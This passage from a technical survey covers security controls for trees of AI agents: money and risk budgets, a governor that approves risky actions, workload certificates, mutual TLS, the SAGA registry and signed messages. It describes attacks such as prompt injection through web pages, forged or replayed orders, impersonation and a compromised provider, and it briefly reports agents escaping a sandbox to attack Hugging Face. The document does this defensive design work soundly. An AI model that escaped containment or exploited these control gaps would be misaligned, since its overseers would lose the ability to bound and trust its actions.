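Agents with contracts also used 23% fewer text tokens on 24 crisis-communication tasks, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted an answer.

### Refunds for work that may still finish

Returning unspent money to the parent lets a budget cover more work, but it is risky when a child has stopped responding. Suppose the research agent has 20 cents and gives 10 cents to each of two search agents, A and B, for one paid search each. B completes its search. A sends its request, but the reply gets lost. After a minute the harness treats A as failed, refunds its 10 cents and gives them to B, which runs another search. Then A's original search goes through. The agents have now spent 30 cents from a 20-cent budget, although every allocation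 obeyed the conservation rule.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that a longer timeout can't solve this, because however long the harness waits, it can't tell a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late. They propose keeping the money reserved until the service that carries out the action provides evidence. A receipt settles the charge and releases any remainder. A full refund requires proof that the service never accepted the request and will reject it if it arrives now. Without a receipt or this proof, the money stays locked or the harness writes it off. The design puts safety ahead of using the full budget, and it works only if every paid action passes through a service that follows these rules.

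Zhu and Wang also prove a limit on what any such system can do. Suppose two agents lose contact while 10 cents of the budget belongs to neither. If each may spend the money without asking, both might spend it. The harness has to assign the money to one of them beforehand or make them wait until contact returns.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon in which parent agents already lend budget to their children. The harness refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining balance, and returns a child's loan when the child retires. A computer-checked proof shows that a subtree can't spend more than its root's budget, but it covers only a single batch of loans, not the later loans and returns where Zhu and Wang's problem arises.

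### A budget for risk

Money is a poor measure of danger, since an agent can leak a customer database for less than a cent. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) therefore applies the conservation rule to the probability of serious harm instead. It separates creating an agent from giving it the power to act, which produces two trees. Outside controls prevent agents in the sandbox tree from causing the harm in question, for example by restricting them to a copy of the files and blocking network access. Agents in the authority tree have received a power that could cause that harm.

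The operator first decides what counts as serious harm. For the market report, this might be the internal sales figures reaching someone outside the company. Fifty agents could draft and compare versions of the report without adding to that risk if they worked on a machine with no outside connection. An agent that asks to email the finished report is asking to cross the boundary, a step Wang calls activation.

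Wang's method, Progressive Risk Vesting, starts with a risk budget δ for the whole job, such as 5%. A program called the governor handles each request for activation as follows:

1. It fixes the details of the request and records which agent made it and where that agent sits in the tree.
2. It applies the operator's fixed rules and rejects anything they forbid.
3. It obtains an upper bound on the probability that this action causes the harm. Wang calls the bound a certificate, but it is unrelated to the certificates that vouch for public keys, so "risk estimate" is used here.
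4. If the estimate exceeds the risk budget left to that branch, it denies the request or asks for a narrower one.
5. Otherwise it deducts the estimate and authorises one action, in a single atomic step.

The governor never refunds a charge once the agent has received the power to act, and a retry needs a new estimate and a new charge. Actions that a person approves still go through the ledger. Agents can divide a risk budget among their children under the same rule as a money budget, s_v + ΣB_u ≤ B_v.

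### Why the risk budget holds

Let Hᵢ be the event that activation i causes the harm, let Fᵢ₋₁ be everything the governor knew just before approving it, and let aᵢ be the charge. The method requires that P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) ≤ aᵢ for every activation and that the charges never add up to more than δ. Then

P(any harm) ≤ ΣP(Hᵢ) = ΣE[P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁)] ≤ E[Σaᵢ] ≤ δ

The first step uses the union bound, which limits the probability of at least one of several events to the sum of their probabilities. The next step rewrites each probability as the average of the values the governor would have calculated in each possible history. Each of those values is at most aᵢ, and the ledger keeps the sum of the charges within δ.

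The union bound doesn't require independent events, so the result holds even if the agents' failures are linked. It also holds if the tree grows in response to what the agents find. If the budget is 5% and each activation uses one percentage point of it, the governor can approve five activations. If their failures were independent, the true risk would be at most 4.9%, so the union bound is only slightly looser than a bound that assumes independence.

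The condition on Fᵢ₋₁ is difficult to meet because a risk estimate has to remain valid given all the information that led to the request, including why a parent chose this branch over others. Wang gives an example in which half of all candidate actions are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2r, so an estimate of r is correct on average. But if parents tend to pass the difficult cases to their children, and those are the dangerous half, the true risk of each approved action is 2r. Five activations charged at 1% each would then carry a total risk of nearly 10% if they were independent, while the ledger would show 5%.

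The weakest part of the proposal is that Wang assumes valid estimates of each action's risk exist and doesn't show how to produce them. It takes about 300 trials without harm to show with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The trials would have to resemble the requests that reach the governor in use, and an attacker who plants instructions in web pages can change those requests. Wang acknowledges that a score from a monitoring model isn't enough. The proof's guarantee for the whole tree holds only if the estimates for single actions are good.

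### Charging for action instead of creation

A system could instead charge each agent's risk to the budget when its parent creates it. Wang proves that, with the same rules and charges, charging at activation never makes the best achievable result worse. Every agent that acts must first be created, so any plan that stays within the budget when agents are charged at creation also stays within it when they are charged at activation.

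A simulation of 200,000 jobs illustrates the gain from late charging. In each job, a parent creates several candidates, sees a noisy score for each and activates the one with the highest score. The risk budget is 0.05 and each charge is 0.01, so early charging allows at most five candidates. Late charging allows any number, and 14 was best. Net utility is the chosen candidate's quality minus 0.004 for every candidate created. Its mean was 0.697 with early charging and 0.737 with late charging, a gain of 5.75%.

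The size of this gain depends on numbers Wang chose, including how little of the budget each candidate uses and how accurate the scores are. It also depends on early charges being final. If the governor refunded the charge for each discarded candidate that had never left the sandbox, a parent could keep the best one so far, discard the others and create more. It could then examine 14 candidates under early charging too, though more slowly. The simulation supports leaving harmless candidates out of the risk ledger, but it doesn't show how much real agents would gain.

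### How fast authority spreads

Wang also asks what happens without a ledger, when agents with authority keep passing it on. Suppose each of them creates m candidates on average and each candidate receives authority with probability s. The average number of children with authority is then

R = ms

Wang calls this the authority reproduction number. As with the reproduction number of an infectious disease, chains of authority die out when it is below 1 and can continue forever when it is above 1. If each agent with authority causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the probability h that the whole tree stays harmless satisfies h = (1 − p)ψ(h). Here 1 − p is the probability that the first agent causes no harm, and ψ(h) is the probability that none of its children's branches does. When the number of candidates follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts,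 ψ(h) = e^(R(h − 1)).

| R | Total harm if p = 0.005 | Total harm if p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

Below the threshold, total harm is roughly p/(1 − R), so making each agent ten times safer makes the tree ten times safer. At R = 1, total harm is close to √(2p), so the same improvement reduces it only by a factor of about three. Above the threshold, making agents safer hardly helps, because the chain of authority may never end, and in an endless chain even a tiny risk per agent eventually leads to harm. At R = 1.4, the chance of an endless chain is 51.10%.

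The threshold applies only to agents that receive authority. An agent can create three candidates on average and stay below it if fewer than a third of them receive authority. But if every child inherits its parent's credentials, s is 1 and R equals m, so the tree is above the threshold as soon as agents with authority average more than one child each. Sharing credentials is therefore much more dangerous in a tree that can keep growing.

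The 51.86% figure is for a tree with no depth limit. Applying Wang's equation level by level, with R = 1.4, p = 0.005 and at most three levels below the first agent, gives a total harm of about 3.4%. This depth limit therefore removes most of the danger, although 3.4% is still nearly seven times the risk from a single agent.

The model also assumes that agents fail independently, which is unlikely when they all run the same language model and use the same tools. Wang considers a shared defect that exists with probability γ and always leads to harm. Total harm is then γ plus (1 − γ) times the figure from the model, so it can't fall below γ however low R is. With γ at 1%, the 1.23% in the table becomes about 2.2%. The union bound doesn't need independence, so the risk ledger can account for shared defects, but only if each risk estimate includes the chance of such a defect.

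Wang suggests a design target based on the expected size of the authority tree, 1/(1 − R). If each activation is charged r, the expected total charge stays within δ as long as R is at most 1 − r/δ. With a 1% charge and a 5% budget, R can be at most 0.8, which allows an average of up to five agents with authority. A particular tree can still grow much larger than the average, so the ledger is still needed.

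For trees with several kinds of agent, such as planners and deployers, Wang sets up an optimisation problem that maximises useful work within limits on expected risk and computing. The solution sets a minimum amount of useful work that each unit of risk and each unit of computing must yield. If each additional child with authority adds less useful work per unit of risk than the one before, an agent should keep adding them until the next would fall below the minimum for risk. This method also limits only average risk and computing over many jobs, and it requires estimates of how useful each kind of agent is.

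Wang's figures all come from equations and simulations, not from running agents. Wang proposes testing the method against unrestricted spawning and early charging, using disposable coding environments and simulated banking tasks. The main measures would be how often agents take catastrophic actions and how much useful work they finish.

### Two ledgers and one sandbox

Agents need a money budget as well as a risk budget. Sandboxed agents use none of the risk budget in Wang's ledger, so that budget alone would allow a million of them. They still use computing power, and their number can grow without end if each one creates more than one other on average. Wang therefore calls for separate limits on computing and on the number of agents running at once. The research agent's 50 cents would limit how many drafts and searches it can pay for, while the risk budget would limit how often anyone can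 email the result.

The zero charge for sandboxed agents is justified only if the sandbox contains them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. A risk ledger that counted them as isolated would have charged nothing for creating them, and if they reached outside systems without asking a governor, it would have charged nothing for the attack either.

Both ledgers also have to debit the right account. If the search agent can submit a request under the orchestrator's name, it can spend the orchestrator's balance of several dollars instead of its own 10 cents, and the conservation rule will still appear to hold. Wang's governor records the requester's identity before deducting anything, but it needs a reliable way to establish that identity.

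## Certificates and mutual authentication for agents

A non-human identity is one issued to software instead of a person. Companies already have far more of these than staff accounts. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 for every human identity. Administrators can't hand out passwords on that scale, least of all to search agents that exist for two minutes, so the identity has to come from software that can observe what is running and attest to its identity.

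### How a running program gets a certificate

SPIFFE, an open standard older than AI agents, does this for any running program, or "workload". Its main implementation, SPIRE, consists of a central server that signs credentials and a small program on each machine. SPIRE's name for the small program is "agent", but it contains no language model, so "helper" is a clearer word. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the procedure, which for the research agent in the market report would run as follows:

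1. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, for example, it presents an identity document that the server checks with Amazon.
2. The server sends the helper the entries for programs that belong on that machine. An operator has written these in advance. Each entry pairs a name, such as "research-agent", with properties the program must have, such as a user ID or a file path.
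3. The helper generates a key pair for each entry. The server signs a certificate for each public key, and the helper stores the results.
4. The research agent's harness starts and asks the helper for its identity. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
5. If the properties match an entry, the helper hands over the certificate and its private key. It replaces them before they expire.

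The harness needs no starting password because the helper identifies it by observation. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes the interface between them as unauthenticated by design, so the helper has to run on the same machine as the programs it serves. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that the method also depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure. A company can vouch for agents on its own machines, but it has to trust a supplier's server to vouch for the supplier's agents.

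Certificates last one hour by default, according to CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, so a thief can use a stolen key for an hour at most. But if a search agent finishes after two minutes, its certificate could remain valid for another 58. An operator can cut off a compromised agent by refusing to renew its certificate. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that this takes effect only when the current certificate expires, unless the other side checks a list of revoked identities during each handshake.

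SPIFFE credentials come in two formats. An X.509 certificate, the format websites use, works only with its private key. A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a signed text record that a program sends with a request, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it. SPIFFE therefore recommends X.509 wherever possible.

### A handshake between the orchestrator and the research agent

TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, usually requires only the server to present a certificate. The client identifies itself later with a password or another copyable credential. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates before either acts on a message. The agents' harnesses handle this exchange, and the models never receive the keys.

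Suppose that the orchestrator opens the connection. Under the current standard, which Rescorla sets out in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), the two sides exchange these messages:

1. **ClientHello.** The orchestrator sends a fresh random number, the encryption methods it supports and a temporary public key. This proves nothing about who it is.
2. **ServerHello.** The research agent chooses a method and sends its own random number and temporary public key. Each side combines its own temporary private key with the other's public one, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who has seen only the public keys can't compute it. Both sides encrypt everything that follows.
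3. **EncryptedExtensions and CertificateRequest.** The research agent sends some remaining settings and asks for the orchestrator's certificate. Without this request, the orchestrator would stay anonymous.
4. **Certificate and CertificateVerify.** The research agent sends its certificate and a signature over the whole handshake so far. The certificate is public, so anyone could send it, and the signature is what proves the sender's identity. It covers both random numbers, so an attacker can't reuse one from an earlier connection.
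5. **Finished.** The research agent sends a shared-key code computed over the whole handshake, which exposes any change that someone made on the way.
6. **The orchestrator's reply.** The orchestrator checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, the expiry date, the name, the handshake signature and the code. It then sends its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages, and the research agent makes the same checks.

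The orchestrator can now send the task message, and nobody in between can read or change it.

The name check is easy to omit because Rescorla's standard leaves the interpretation of certificates to the software that uses TLS. If the orchestrator's harness accepted any certificate from the company's issuer, the search agent could use its own genuine certificate to pose as the research agent. TLS also lets a server send data before the client has authenticated itself, so the research agent's harness should hold back anything confidential until step 6 is complete. When two sides have connected before, an optional fast mode lets the client send data in its first message. That data lacks the usual protection against replay, so the fast mode is a poor choice for an order that spends money.

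Quantum computers could eventually break the signatures that most certificates use today, and draft guidance from the US standards agency would retire them by 2035. Their replacements are much larger. An ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for the common ECDSA type. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* attributes the overhead to sending these bytes, since checking an ML-DSA signature is faster than checking an ECDSA one. This overhead would affect large teams of short-lived agents most, because they make many new connections and send little over each one.

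### What the certificate should name

The issuer has to decide what the name in a certificate refers to, and each choice supports a different conclusion:

| The certificate names | A verifier can conclude | If the prompt or model changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which trained model the agent uses | A new model needs a new certificate, but a new prompt doesn't |
| The code and prompt | Which program and starting instructions are in use | Any edit to them needs a new certificate |
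| The running instance | Which process is at the other end | The certificate stays valid unless the change alters a property the issuer checks |
| The operator | Which organisation runs the agent | The certificate stays valid |
| The principal | On whose behalf the agent acts | The certificate stays valid |

SPIRE identifies the running instance by properties such as its user ID and file path. Otsuka and colleagues write that this kind of identity "authenticates the container and not the content". If a developer edits a prompt that the harness loads from a database, those properties stay the same, and the research agent keeps its certificate while following different instructions. It also keeps its certificate if the harness switches to another model.

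An attacker can exploit this by offering a useful agent and changing what it does after a company approves it. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* recommends approving one version by its hash and checking each new version before accepting it. If the certificate includes a hash of the code and prompt, a verifier can reject unrecognized versions. Even fixing a typo then requires a new certificate, and every verifier needs an up-to-date list of approved hashes.

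Special hardware can supply the evidence for such a hash. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor isolates the software from the machine's owner and can sign a measurement of what it has loaded. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a way to tie this evidence to a TLS connection. When both ends supplied evidence, responses took 6.69 milliseconds longer on a fast network and 4.21 to 4.68 milliseconds longer with added network delay. These increases are negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

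Even this evidence has two gaps. First, most harnesses send their prompts to a model on a provider's servers, and a measurement of the harness's machine doesn't cover those servers. Second, the hash covers only the starting prompt. When the search agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, the page joins the model's input after the measurement, and the certificate remains correct.

For the market report, the handshake is most useful if it identifies the running instance, because the orchestrator needs to reach the research agent it created and not another copy. The operator and the principal matter more for deciding who is responsible for a mistake. They can be named in separate signed statements, so that a change of client doesn't require a new identity for the program.

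### Identities for agents that live two minutes

Giving each agent instance its own certificate is hard when agents appear and disappear quickly. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) argues that issuing X.509 certificates takes too long for short-lived agents, and that SPIRE needs too much dedicated infrastructure. The delay seems the weaker objection. In the SAGA system described below, the central service took 213 milliseconds to register an agent, including the certificate, which is a small delay for a search agent that runs for two minutes. Registering 1,000 agents one at a time would take more than three and a half minutes, but the service could work on many at once. SPIRE avoids most of the wait by preparing certificates before programs ask for them.

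Preparing certificates in advance creates a different problem, because several agents can end up with the same identity. If twenty search agents on one machine match the same entry, the helper gives all of them the same stored certificate. Many harnesses don't even start a separate process for a sub-agent, only a new conversation with the model, so the parent and all its children run as one program and share an identity. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity can distinguish thousands of copies of an agent, but that requires each copy to run as its own workload with its own entry.

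Agents can instead create keys inside the tree. In Prakash's protocol, a short-lived sub-agent can use its public key as its name. The parent signs a statement that this key belongs to its child, and nobody has to contact an issuer or look anything up. Prakash measured 2.35 milliseconds of overhead for the whole protocol in a system of several agents, or 0.086% of the total time.

The saving removes a source of independent evidence. A verifier learns that the parent vouches for the child's key, but no platform has checked which program holds it. If the parent generates the private key, it can also sign as the child, so the child's harness should generate the pair and pass only the public key to the parent. A parent can also invent any number of children. *InterSAGE* (2026) keeps a link to a central registry, where revoking one agent's credential also invalidates those of all its descendants.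 If someone took over the research agent, revoking its credential would also cut off its search agents.

### Signed agent cards and decentralized identifiers

Agents from different companies also need a way to find each other. Google introduced the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol for this purpose. Each agent publishes a card that lists its name, skills, address and how to authenticate to it. The publisher can sign the card so that readers can check that nobody has altered it.

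A signed card can still contain false information. Prakash describes the identities on A2A cards as self-declared, and Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorization to other protocols. A fraudster could use a valid key to sign a card for the misspelled "Market Reserch Agent". The orchestrator still has to decide whether it trusts the signer. It also has to check in the TLS handshake that the program at the listed address belongs to the card, because otherwise an impostor could copy a genuine card.

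Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) are a W3C web standard for identities that don't depend on one company's login system. An agent's DID points to a document that contains the agent's public keys. The agent proves that it controls the DID by signing a random text that the verifier has just chosen. Other parties can issue verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the agent, such as "this agent works for the sales department". *AgentDID* (2026) argues that central login services would slow down and become points of failure when very many agents authenticate at once.

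Anyone can create an identifier, so a verifier still needs a reason to trust it. Prakash calls this circular, because the reason is usually a central authority. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, observe that part of the trust moves to the directory that stores the documents. They add that ordinary domain names with website certificates could also identify agents, but domain registrars would then be the central parties. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), DIDs also do not show that an agent has legal authority to act or that nobody has modified it since it received its credentials.

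DID messages can also be slow. *Secure and Trustful Cross-domain Communication with Decentralized Identifiers in 5G and Beyond* (2025) reports average delays of 44 milliseconds for one version of a DID messaging protocol and 158 for another, compared with 5 for TLS. Each average comes from only ten runs, and the two versions used different software, so the gap between their delays is weak evidence about the protocols themselves. In the slower version, fetching DID documents took up most of the processing time, much of which could be avoided by caching the documents. The remaining difference from TLS exists because TLS sets up keys once per connection, while the DID protocol sets them up for every message.

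DIDs and SPIFFE can be used together. The design in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* uses a SPIFFE certificate to authenticate an agent's DID, so the platform supplies the evidence about the running program and the DID supplies the portable name.

### SAGA

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes the most fully worked-out system for contact between agents with different owners. Mutual TLS establishes which agent is calling, and SAGA adds rules about which agents may call and how often.

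A central service, the Provider, keeps one registry of users and another of agents. Users register with a certificate and pass a check that they are human. For each agent, the user generates TLS keys, a long-term access key and a batch of one-time keys. The user then signs the agent's details and uploads the public half of each key pair. The Provider verifies the signatures, confirms that the name is unused and signs the finished record.

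The user also writes a contact policy, which sets how many one-time keys each caller may have. In one example, Alice's calendar agent matches three rules: 15 keys for that agent, 10 for any calendar agent at her company and 25 for any agent there. The most specific rule applies, so the agent gets 15. A user can block a caller by setting its limit to −1.

Suppose that the research agent belongs to another firm and the orchestrator wants to hire it:

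1. The orchestrator asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks the research agent's policy, sends its address and one of its one-time public keys, and reduces the orchestrator's allowance by one.
2. The two agents open a mutual TLS connection. The orchestrator presents the one-time key and its own signed registration record.
3. Both sides compute a shared key by the Diffie–Hellman method. If the orchestrator's long-term secret is x and the secret half of the one-time key is y, the public halves are gˣ and gʸ (modulo a large prime number). The orchestrator computes (gʸ)ˣ, the research agent computes (gˣ)ʸ, and both get gˣʸ.
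4. The research agent creates a contact token. It contains a random number, the times of issue and expiry, the maximum number of requests and the orchestrator's public key. The research agent encrypts it under the shared key and sends it.
5. The orchestrator attaches the contact token to every request. The research agent checks that the token belongs to this caller, hasn't expired and has requests left.

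After step 1, the Provider is not involved again until the contact token runs out. An allowance of 15 keys, with a limit of 10 requests per contact token, permits 150 requests in total. After that, the research agent's owner must approve more.

#### Security and cost

Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks. Seven failed, including calls made without a valid certificate, with an expired contact token, with a token stolen from another agent, and with another agent's registration record. The eighth attacker held a valid contact token, and the victim accepted its requests until the token expired or was used up. These tests show that the software follows its design, but not that the design is free of security holes. The version Syros and colleagues (2026) presented at the NDSS security conference provides stronger evidence. It uses two protocol checkers, ProVerif and Verifpal, to prove that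 an attacker who controls the network can neither impersonate a registered agent nor read the messages.

The proofs assume that the Provider is honest and that private keys stay secret. Protection against prompt injection is explicitly out of scope, so an attacker who takes over the orchestrator through a web page can use any contact tokens it holds.

SAGA also fits agent trees poorly. Only people can register agents, which prevents an agent from giving its copies new identities. But this also means a legitimate sub-agent has to wait for a person to register it or use its parent's keys. If sub-agents use their parent's keys, the whole tree shares one allowance, which is useful as a limit, but the receiver can't tell which sub-agent sent a request.

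The cost of m requests with a limit of Q per contact token is

(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × ⌈m/Q⌉

where 7 ms is the time for the cryptography and the brackets mean rounding up. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, 100 requests cost 10.7 seconds if every request needs a new contact token, and 1.07 seconds if each token covers ten. A higher limit saves time but gives an attacker who takes over an agent more requests before the next check. In trials with agents on different continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and 6 minutes, which is less than 0.6%. Faster models would raise that share, though the delay would still be short.

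The 2026 version spreads the Provider over several machines and can serve about 270 million agents. That figure seems to depend on contact tokens lasting about a day. Syros and colleagues report a capacity of 100,000 to 200,000 key requests a minute, and issuing every agent one new key would take 22.5 hours even at the higher rate.

#### When the Provider is the attacker

The Provider controls every first contact, so it is the obvious target. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports attacks carried out from a compromised Provider. Such a Provider can skip the human check and admit agents that nobody can trace, hand out extra one-time keys to callers the policy forbids, or ignore a user's request to shut down a rogue agent. Keeping several copies of the Provider, as the 2026 version does, protects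 against crashes but not against a copy that sends false information.

The strongest remedy requires a large majority of the copies to agree on every operation, and it reduces the number of requests the system can handle to about 1% of SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps that number at about 95%, and having users' agents send the Provider test requests keeps it at about 85%, but both detect most kinds of misconduct only after it happens. A mixed design reserves the strict protection for the most sensitive agents, which seems a sensible compromise because a slow check is justified for an agent that can move money but not for one that looks up opening hours.

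*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) replaces SAGA's cryptography with methods that should resist quantum computers, and it limits the number of messages as well as contacts. The message limit uses a hash chain. The sender starts from a secret s₀ and applies a hash function n times, so that sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁). The sender's owner signs the last value, sₙ. The first message reveals sₙ₋₁, which the receiver checks by hashing it once to get sₙ. The second reveals sₙ₋₂, which hashes to sₙ₋₁, and so on. After n messages the sender has no values left. Nobody else can produce the next value, because that would mean running the hash function backwards.

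*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) adapts SAGA's one-time-key exchange to tool calls. Each call carries a code that only the holder of the shared key can compute, so a copied contact token is useless without that key.

### The caller behind the caller

Mutual TLS identifies the program at the other end of one connection. When the research agent orders a search, the search agent's harness receives the research agent's certificate. The handshake doesn't show that the orchestrator asked for the work or that a user is paying for it. The research agent can state both in its message, but only as unverified text. If the research agent asks a file server for the sales figures, the server can't determine whether the request began with the user or with hidden instructions on a web page.

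The same thing happens when the intermediary is ordinary software. Many companies route traffic through a gateway that decrypts each message, inspects it and forwards it over a new connection. The research agent then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the orchestrator's. SPIFFE's documentation lists this as a case where a JWT may be the only option, even though someone who copies a JWT can replay it.

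TLS also gives the recipient no way to prove later who sent a message, because both sides hold the keys that protect it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that workload identity systems tie an identity to a program or a session, not to each message. The search agent can verify an order that reaches it through intermediaries only if the orchestrator signs the order and the signature stays attached to it.

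## Signing and checking a single message

Mutual TLS protects a message only while it is moving between two programs, but a message can pass through several before an agent acts on it. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* describes a common case in which one agent puts a message in a queue, which holds it until another agent is ready. Anyone who can write to the queue can change the text, and the receiving agent can't detect the change. Messages are similarly exposed at gateways that decrypt and forward them.

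A message's signature travels with its text, so a receiver can still check it after the message has been queued or archived. Not every message needs a signature. AWS considers TLS with authentication typically sufficient when agents communicate directly within one trust zone (a group that the operator trusts equally).

### The fields of a signed message

A signature shows only that someone with the private key signed certain bytes, so those bytes have to include everything the receiver relies on. The table lists the fields in the research agent's order for a 10-cent search and, for each field, an attack that works if the sender leaves it out. A nonce is a random number that the sender uses only once.

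| Field | Value in the order | Attack if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | research-agent-1 | If one harness signs for several agents with the same key, a relay can pass off one agent's message as another's |
| Recipient | search-agent-2 | An attacker forwards the order to other search agents, which carry it out too |
| Task identifier | report-31 | An attacker inserts a genuine "stop work" message from a different job |
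| Time | 10:00:00 | An attacker delivers the order after a later correction, and the receiver can't tell which is newer |
| Expiry | 10:02:00 | An attacker holds back the order and delivers it days later, when nobody wants the search |
| Nonce | a random 128-bit number | An attacker delivers the same order another 49 times before it expires |
| Hash of the message answered | empty, because the order starts the exchange | An attacker attaches a genuine "yes" to a different question |
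| Body | "Find last year's sales. Budget: 10 cents." | A relay changes "cents" to "dollars" |

When one task involves several questions, the hash of the message being answered shows which question each answer belongs to. Suppose the research agent asks the orchestrator whether it may spend another 10 cents and, separately, whether it may send the internal sales figures to an outside analyst. The orchestrator signs a "yes" to the spending and a "no" to sending the figures. If the answers don't identify their questions, a relay can swap them, and both signatures remain valid. If each answer includes the hash of its question, the research agent's harness detects the swap. *RFC 9421*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, defines HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web messages in which the signature on a response can cover parts of the request for this purpose.

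The harness should fill in every field except the body. If the model wrote the recipient or the expiry time, hidden instructions on a web page could cause it to change them before the harness signed the message.

### From message to signature

Signature algorithms work on bytes, and the same message can be written as many different byte sequences. Agents usually exchange messages in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. Most programs treat `{"cents":10,"task":31}` and `{ "task": 31, "cents": 10.0 }` as the same message, but their hashes are different. If a gateway rewrites a signed message from one form to the other, the signature check will reject it even though it is genuine.

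Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, solve this with a canonical form, a single agreed way to write any JSON message. It removes the spaces between elements and sorts the fields by name, but leaves the order of lists alone. It writes each number in one fixed way, so that 10.0 becomes 10, and does the same for special characters. With C(m) as the canonical form of message m, the sender's harness signs it as follows:

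1. It fills in the fields and computes C(m).
2. It computes the hash h = H(C(m)), for example with the SHA-256 function.
3. It computes the signature s = Sign(private key, h).
4. It sends the message with s and the name of the key.

The receiver computes C(m) and h from the message it received, then runs Verify(public key, h, s), which returns true or false. Some algorithms hash their input, so the harness can give them C(m) directly. A reply can still include the hash as a short identifier for the message.

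The canonical form works only for messages that follow a stricter version of JSON, which forbids two fields with the same name. When a name is repeated, some programs use the first value and others the last. Without the rule, an attacker who got `{"cents":10,"cents":1000}` signed might make the program that checks the budget read 10 while the one that spends it reads 1,000. Long JSON numbers can also lose precision, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long integers as text. A 128-bit nonce sent as a number would get rounded, so two different nonces could become the same.

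JSON Web Signature (JWS) avoids these problems by signing the exact bytes and sending them in an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few safe symbols. The JWTs that SPIFFE issues use this format. The receiver checks the bytes that arrived, so it doesn't need a canonical form that the two sides might compute differently. For that reason, signing exact bytes seems the safer default for agents, although people have to decode a message before they can read it in a log.

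With HTTP Message Signatures, the sender instead signs chosen parts of a web request, such as its address and particular headers. The signature stays valid through many of the changes that gateways make, including reordering headers and switching to another version of HTTP. To cover the body, the sender has to put a hash of it in a header and sign that header.

This flexibility makes it easy to sign too little. In an example on the website sysdesign-wiki, a signature with a nonce and a one-hour lifetime covers only the destination's domain and the address of the signing agent. Someone who intercepted that request could replace the body, and the signature would still be valid. That may be acceptable when a program is only identifying itself to a website, but not when the message is an order to spend money. Backman and colleagues require each application to specify which parts a signature must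 cover, and require the receiver to reject messages whose signatures cover less.

### The receiver's checks

The receiving harness should make these checks in order and discard the message if any of them fails:

1. **Format.** The message is below a size limit, follows the strict JSON rules and has every required field.
2. **Key.** The named key belongs to the stated sender according to a valid certificate, and the algorithm is the one the receiver expects for that key.
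3. **Signature.** Verify returns true.
4. **Recipient.** The message is addressed to this agent.
5. **Time.** The message has not expired, its start time isn't in the future, and its lifetime is no longer than the receiver allows. A small allowance covers clocks that disagree.
6. **Context.** The task is open, the sender has a role in it, and any reply matches a question that this agent asked.
7. **Nonce.** The harness has not seen this sender use this nonce before. It looks up the nonce and records it in one atomic step.
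8. **Authority.** The sender may request this action, which requires evidence beyond the signature.

Only then does the harness pass the body to the model.

The harness has to check the signature before the nonce. If it recorded nonces from unverified messages, an attacker could copy the nonce from a genuine order into a forged message and deliver the forgery first. The harness would reject the forgery for its bad signature, then reject the genuine order as a repeat. As with budgets, the harness checks and records the nonce in one atomic step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass.

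An expiry time keeps the list of nonces short, because the harness can delete each one when its message expires. By Little's law, a harness that receives 10 messages a second, each valid for two minutes, holds about 1,200 nonces. At 16 bytes each, they take up about 19 kilobytes. If messages were valid for a day, it would hold 864,000 nonces. With a very short lifetime, however, genuine orders will expire if the queue is slow.

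If a harness loses the list in a restart, it should refuse messages dated before the restart. If several copies of a harness share the work, they need a common list, or each copy could accept the same order once. Some queues accidentally deliver a message twice, so checking for repeats is useful even without an attacker. AWS's implementation steps cover signing, verification and keys, but don't include a replay check.

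### A forged order and a replayed order

Suppose an attacker sends the research agent a note that names the orchestrator as the sender. The note raises the budget to $5 and asks the agent to send its findings to a new address. The attacker can try several ways to make it pass:

- Signing with their own key fails at step 3 because the harness checks the signature against the orchestrator's public key.
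- Copying the signature from a genuine order also fails at step 3, since the new text has a different hash.
- Registering an agent with the similar name "orchestratar" and signing with its key gets past step 3, but fails at step 6 because that agent has no role in the task.

In each case the harness discards the note before the model reads it, so the persuasiveness of the text is irrelevant.

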